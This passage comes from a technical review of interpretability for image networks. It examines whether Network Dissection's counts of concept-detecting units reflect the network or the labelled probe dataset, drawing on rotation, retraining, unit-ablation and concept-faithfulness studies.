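Every choice in Network Dissection has a counterpart here. The grid sets the level of detail, and Chiaburu and colleagues write that it strongly influences the explanations. The captioning model's wording replaces the vocabulary, and the ten images replace the activation threshold. The score is an average over features, so a count of interpretable features would also need a cut-off.

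The mixture of strongest and random images is also a weak test of labels that are too broad, as *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* found for correlation on such samples. Suppose a feature responds only to poodles but gets the label "dog", and 5% of the photographs show other dogs. In 77% of draws, none of the five random images shows another dog, so nothing in the test counts against "dog". If half of the photographs showed other dogs, this would happen in only 3% of draws, and the same label for the same feature would usually score lower.

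Chiaburu and colleagues used three collections: CUB, 100 classes of ImageNet, and Caltech 101, most of whose photographs show a single object. They compared their score with common measures of autoencoder quality, including how well the autoencoder reproduces the activations, how few features it uses and how similar the images that activate a feature are. These measures did not correlate with one another or with the new score, so researchers using different measures could disagree about which autoencoder has more interpretable features. The group reports that a user study supports its score, but the scoring used ten images per feature, so noise may explain some of the lack of correlation.

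Overlap scores are also harder to interpret for transformers, because each patch can take in information from the whole image. A feature might be active on patches of sky because of an airplane elsewhere in the photograph, but Network Dissection's score would label it "sky". *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that explanations based on the most strongly activating images may fail for features whose cause lies outside the active patches.

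Some researchers have gone back to human labels. Chiaburu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Klotz and colleagues that evaluates features against the concepts annotated in CUB and COCO. This avoids the errors of a labelling model, but features can then match only annotated concepts.

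## Does the count describe the network or the labelled dataset?

Changing the images, the words or the scoring rules can change a unit's label while the network stays the same. If changing only the network also changes the count, the count must describe something about the network.

### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues ran this experiment in 2017 on the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places, which has 256 units. Earlier researchers had reported that random mixtures of units looked just as meaningful as single units. If so, recognisable concepts would lie in almost every direction, and a label on one unit would mean little. The alternative is that training lines concepts up with individual units. The group tested this in three steps:

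1. They drew a random rotation $Q$, a table of 256 × 256 weights that turns one list of 256 activations into another of the same length.
2. They replaced the activations $f(x)$ at each position of the map with $r = Qf(x)$, so that each new unit was a weighted sum of all 256 old ones.
3. They labelled the new units with Broden and counted the unique detectors.

Each new unit is a weighted sum of 256 old units. The squared weights add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16 in size. An old unit that responded to lamps therefore contributes about a sixteenth of its activation to every new unit.

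The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. The rotation destroys no information, because the layers above, $g$, can simply undo it:

$$g(Q^{T}r) = g(f(x))$$

The group also applied partial rotations $Q^{\alpha}$, which follow the shortest path from no rotation ($\alpha = 0$) to the full one ($\alpha = 1$). The count fell as $\alpha$ increased.

In their longer account, Zhou and colleagues checked whether a network can learn from a rotated layer without being given the inverse rotation. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet with 50.3% accuracy on Places365 and retrained the top layers from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on Places365 and one on ImageNet. The number of detectors fell in both, and fell further in the Places network, which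 had more to begin with.

The count measures how the layer divides its information among its units. Broden was the same before and after the rotation, so the dataset alone can't explain the fall in the count. The two versions of the network also produce identical outputs, so the count can't be a measure of how well the network performs or how much information it has about lamps.

The 80% still depends on Broden's words and on the usual cut-offs. Many units score close to the 0.04 cut-off, so a different one would probably change the percentage. A rotated unit might also respond to something consistent for which Broden has no word. When Zhou and colleagues compared the best single units with the best rotated ones, they found that a rotated unit for "head" had convincing top images but a lower IoU over the whole dataset, a difference that people judging only by top images could easily have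 missed.

### Networks without special directions

The result doesn't hold for every network. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* repeats the rotation experiment on three networks trained on ImageNet. The share of interpretable units fell with rotation in an ordinary ResNet-50, stayed constant in a ResNet-50 without the ReLU at the end of each block, and rose in a ConvNeXt, which also lacks an activation function there.

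The paper's explanation is that a ReLU sets each unit's negative values to zero separately, so the only changes of basis that give the same result whether applied before or after it are reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number. A ReLU therefore makes the individual units special, whereas in a layer without one there is no such reason for concepts to line up with units.

The two networks without the final ReLU also had far fewer labelled units before any rotation. Comparing counts would rank them below the ordinary ResNet-50, although they may represent the same concepts in mixtures of units. This may also partly explain why Network Dissection's labels for a ConvNeXt changed so often in the resampling test by Yan, Oikarinen and Weng.

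Bau and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the effect of batch normalisation, whose rescaling may let a network rotate its directions freely during training. Their AlexNet with batch normalisation was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one (50.5% against about 50.0%) but had far fewer unique detectors. Treating the count as a measure of what a network has learned would wrongly imply that the batch-normalised network had learned less.

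### Untrained and partly trained networks

An untrained network is another useful baseline, since any detectors it has can't come from learning. Bau and colleagues list an AlexNet with random weights among the networks they tested, but they don't report a count for it. Random filters still respond more to some colours and edges than to others, so a few units could pass as colour or texture detectors. La Rosa and colleagues found that untrained networks mostly get labels made of common colours, though they used formulas and a wider range of activations.

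The closest published evidence comes from snapshots of one AlexNet during training. Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 steps of 256 images each, which is roughly one pass through the 2.4 million photographs in Places205 and about 3% of the 300,000-step training run. Since the labelled dataset, Broden, stayed the same throughout, learning must account for nearly all of the object detectors.

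Zhou and colleagues also took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued its training on Places365. Of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer, 139 kept their label and 117 (46%) changed. One unit went from white dogs to waterfalls, and two went from dogs to horses and cows. Most of the changed units kept something in common with their old label, such as a similar shape (47 units) or texture (31 units). In the other direction, from Places365 to ImageNet, 121 units (47%) changed label.

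Changing the probe dataset seems to affect a unit's label about as much as retraining the network on a million new images. When Ramaswamy and colleagues swapped ADE20k for Pascal, about half of the units that passed on both datasets got a very different label, though the network was the same. The comparison with retraining is rough, because the two studies used different networks and different definitions of a changed label.

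### A probe dataset full of scenes

The 2017 finding most likely to depend on Broden is that networks trained on Places have more unique detectors than those trained on ImageNet. Bau and colleagues attribute the difference to the task, since scenes consist of many objects and recognising them helps a network classify scenes.

The contents of Broden could instead explain the difference in counts between networks trained on Places and on ImageNet. All 468 of Broden's scene classes come from ADE, as do many of its objects and parts, and ADE's photographs show rooms, streets and landscapes. Places contains many similar photographs. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include 118 breeds of dog, for which Broden has only the label "dog".

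The counts in the short paper by Zhou, Bau and Torralba cover only objects, and the Places networks still had more unique detectors, with 40 against 21 for AlexNet and 84 against 75 for ResNet. Broden's scene classes therefore can't explain the difference directly, but its choice of objects could.

The ResNet gap is small enough for the vocabulary to matter. If Broden split "dog" into ten breeds and the ImageNet network had at least one good unit for each, that network would lose one unique detector and gain ten, for a total of 84, the same as the Places network. An eleventh breed would put it ahead, unless the Places network also matched some of the breeds. Closing the AlexNet gap of 19 would require matching 20 breeds, which seems less likely in a layer of 256 units.

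Other evidence for the ordering predates Broden. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), by several members of the later Network Dissection group, reports that object detectors emerge in a network trained on scenes "even more than when trained with ImageNet". In that study, people judged the units without a fixed word list, so Broden's vocabulary can't have caused the result.

The counts also partly agree with a measure that doesn't use Broden. Bau and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each network's features to recognise 40 kinds of human action, and networks with more unique object detectors tended to do better. But networks trained with labels formed a separate cluster from those trained without them, so much of the relation may come from the gap between the two groups. The best features came from the ResNet trained on ImageNet, which had fewer unique object detectors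 than the one trained on Places365. In the longer account, networks trained on Places did better on collections of scenes and networks trained on ImageNet did better on a collection of objects, so accuracy on a new task also depends on the images chosen.

A probe dataset closer to ImageNet would separate the two explanations. One would label the same two networks twice, once with Broden and once with photographs of single objects, outlined and named as finely as ImageNet's classes. The two datasets would need similar numbers of images and words, and similar base rates. The possible results would mean different things:

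- If the Places network has more unique detectors on both datasets, the ordering probably reflects the networks.
- If each network leads on the dataset that resembles its own training images, the 2017 ordering mostly reflects the match between Broden and Places.
- If the Places network still leads on the new dataset but by much less, both explanations are partly right.

Bau and colleagues did not run this test. Outlining concepts with a segmentation network, as they did in 2020, would make it easier, but their network learned its concept labels from ADE20K, so it would introduce the same bias. CLIP-Dissect can use any images and words, and Oikarinen and Weng found with it a higher share of interpretable units in an ImageNet network than in a Places365 one. This doesn't settle the question, because the networks differ in size and the share of interpretable units is a different quantity from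 the number of unique detectors.

### Removing units

Rotation and retraining show that the count responds to changes in the network, but not whether a unit labelled "bed" helps the network recognise bedrooms. According to Freiesleben, a unit represents beds only if it helps in this way, however well its activations overlap with them.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) set one unit's weights to zero and measured the network's accuracy on photographs it had not trained on. In an AlexNet trained on Places, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. More than half of the units in the last convolutional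 layer each caused a drop of over 10 points in at least one class when removed.

Some of these drops are due to chance, because the group took the worst of 365 classes for each unit. Suppose that removing an irrelevant unit turns 3% of a class's answers from right to wrong and another 3% from wrong to right. With 200 test photographs per class, the worst class would then lose about 5 points by chance, so a drop of 10 points or more is probably real. For ImageNet, with 50 photographs per class and 1,000 classes, the worst class would lose about 11 points by chance, so only larger drops would be convincing.

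A unit's IoU with its label was related to how much removing the unit damaged its worst-affected class, but the unit's selectivity for a class was more strongly related to that damage. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that units aligned with concepts contribute to many classes. For example, beds matter for recognising hotel rooms, youth hostels and bedrooms.

In 2020, Bau and colleagues removed groups of units from the 512 in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16. For each scene class, they used training photographs to rank the units by how much removing each one hurt the network's ability to tell that class from all others. They then measured on new photographs how much removing groups of units hurt that ability, so luck in the ranking couldn't inflate the measured effect. The table shows the results for ski resorts.

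| Units removed | Ski resort against all others (guessing: 50%) | All 365 classes (guessing: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| the other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

For ski resorts, a typical class, the four most important units were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree. Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, close to chance. With 365 classes and 512 units, the average unit is among the top 20 for about 14 classes. Units that were important to many classes tended to have a higher IoU with their labels.

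But the researchers chose these units for their effect on a class and looked at the labels afterwards. The experiment shows that the network's accuracy on each class depends mostly on a few units, and that their labels look sensible. It doesn't show that removing all the units labelled "snow" would reduce accuracy on ski resorts more than removing the same number of other equally active units.

They came closer to such a test with a network that generates pictures of churches, this time choosing units by their label. When they removed the 20 units with the highest IoU for "tree", the area covered by trees in 10,000 generated pictures fell by 53.3%, while the buildings stayed intact. They also switched on the 20 units with the highest IoU for "door", and new doors appeared in plausible places, such as where a window had been, but almost never in the sky or on a tree. The labels correctly predicted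 what these units do, but they are incomplete. Nearly half of the tree area survived, so other units must also help to draw trees.

Freiesleben calls an earlier version of this work on generators a strong step in the right direction. He is less impressed by the work on classifiers. Because removing single units had little effect, he infers that a ResNet could do almost as well without its 37 airplane units. Experiments that removed groups of units make this inference doubtful. In the AlexNet that Zhou and colleagues studied, removing the five most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class by about 28%, and removing ten reduced it by more than 40%, while removing random units made almost no difference. If several units do the same job, removing one will have little effect even if the job matters.

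The group results don't refute him either. The researchers chose the most damaging units they could find, so 37 units chosen for the label "airplane" might do less damage. His main claim is that networks don't store concepts in *single* units, which is compatible with a concept being spread over 20 units.

Removal tests could also help choose between probe datasets, because they use the network's own test photographs and don't depend on Broden. One unit in Ramaswamy and colleagues' network is a tent detector according to ADE20k and a bus detector according to Pascal. If removing it made the network worse at recognising campsites but not bus stations, ADE20k's label would better describe what the unit does. If the network got worse at neither, both labels would be poor guides to the unit's role.

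### Can the concepts reproduce the network's answer?

More recent researchers have tested whether an explanation contains enough information to recover the network's output. In a 2026 conference paper, Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested seven methods that find concepts automatically instead of taking them from a labelled dataset. Each method gives a set of concepts for every class, with a weight for the importance of each. Kumar and Ahuja add up the concepts in the simplest possible way:

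$$\hat y_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\,c_{i,k}$$

Here $c_{i,k}$ is how strongly concept $k$ of class $i$ is present in the image, $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance, and $\hat y_i$ is the predicted score for the class. They compare these scores with the network's real ones. One of their error measures compares the two sets of probabilities over all classes, and is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common.

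They checked the measure on the network's own final weights, an explanation that is perfect by construction, and on randomised versions of it. The error was 0 for the perfect explanation, 0.862 with random importances, and 0.883 when the concepts were random too. Two older measures failed this check. One gave random importances a perfect score, and one version of the other scored the fully random explanation above the perfect one.

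None of the seven methods was faithful by this standard. With five concepts per class on a ResNet-50, the best method, a sparse autoencoder, had an error of 0.195. Another method picked the same top class as the network for 98.9% of the images but had an error of 0.628, because it got the other probabilities wrong. There is no agreed limit below which an explanation counts as faithful, so calling the sparse autoencoder unfaithful is partly a matter of judgement.

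Kumar and Ahuja tested only the final layer and no units labelled with human concepts, so their results don't show that Network Dissection's labels are unfaithful. Their criticism of deletion tests is more relevant, because it also applies to forcing units to zero. They argue that setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly, and that it can put the network in a state that no real image produces, where its behaviour means little.

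Two findings reduce the worry for the classifiers above. Removing random units from AlexNet also creates unnatural states, but it had almost no effect. And when Bau and colleagues (2020) altered photographs slightly so that the VGG-16 misclassified them, the units that changed most were those the removal test had ranked as important to the right class and the wrong one. When the network mistook an altered photograph of a ski resort for a bedroom, its snow, mountain, house and tree units became less active, and its bed, head and sofa units became more active.

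One could also apply the adding-up test to labelled units. In a ResNet, the score for a class is a weighted sum of the units in the last layer, so it is easy to calculate how much of it comes from units that count as detectors. Zhou and colleagues do something similar when they explain a prediction by the units that contribute most to it. For a picture of someone gardening, the labels of those units were person, arm, plate and potted plant. But the result would still depend on the dataset, because with a shorter word list fewer units would have labels, and the labelled part of the score would shrink even though the network had not changed.

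### Three claims that need different evidence

People use the same table of labelled units to support at least three kinds of claim. Choices made outside the network, such as the probe dataset and scoring rules, can weaken some of these claims more than others.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Choices that threaten it most |
|---|---|---|
| This unit detects airplanes | hits and false alarms on new images, ideally from another source, and a removal test if the claim is about the unit's role | vocabulary, base rates, matching score, IoU cut-off, number of images per concept |
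| Network A has more detectors than network B | the same rules for both networks, more than one probe dataset and cut-off, several training runs of each network | a probe dataset closer to one network's training images, the activation threshold, layer width |
| 40% of the units are interpretable | a defence of every setting, and counts for a rotated and an untrained layer | all of them |

For labels of single units, the most direct evidence is that some labels changed in Ramaswamy and colleagues' experiment. This supports their view that an explanation holds only for images like those in the probe dataset. Oikarinen and Weng are more hopeful and treat a label as an estimate that better methods can improve. Their tests on output units and sanity checks on scores are the best available way to improve labels, but they measure only what activates a unit. Freiesleben's objection would apply even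 to a label that described this perfectly, and only experiments such as removing units can answer it.

Gale and colleagues set the strictest standard for detection. Under one of their measures, a unit is selective for a class only if every image of the class activates it more strongly than any other image does. Earlier researchers had found such units in small recurrent networks that recalled lists of words, but Gale and colleagues found nothing close to them in AlexNet. Whether a unit "detects lamps" therefore depends on whether "detects" means that its strongest responses overlap with lamps or that it responds to all lamps and little else.

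Comparing networks is the strongest use of the method that Bau and colleagues proposed, because a flaw in the dataset does little harm if it affects both networks equally. Suppose network A really has 100 unique detectors, network B has 60, and Broden lacks words for 30% of each network's concepts. The counts would be 70 and 42, the same ratio. But if B has 120 detectors, and Broden lacks words for 10% of A's concepts and 50% of B's, the counts would be 90 and 60, and the order would be wrong.

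Comparing an AlexNet with its rotated copy is fairly safe, since both contain the same information and training data plays no part in the difference. Comparing two training runs on the same photographs is also fairly safe. Comparing a network trained on Places with one trained on ImageNet is much less safe, because the two sets of training images differ in how closely they resemble Broden.

When the share of interpretable units is measured in a single network, every choice about the probe dataset and scoring rules directly affects the result, because there is no comparison with another network in which the effects could cancel out. Network Dissection counts 19% of the units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet as object detectors, while Gale and colleagues found no good object detectors there.
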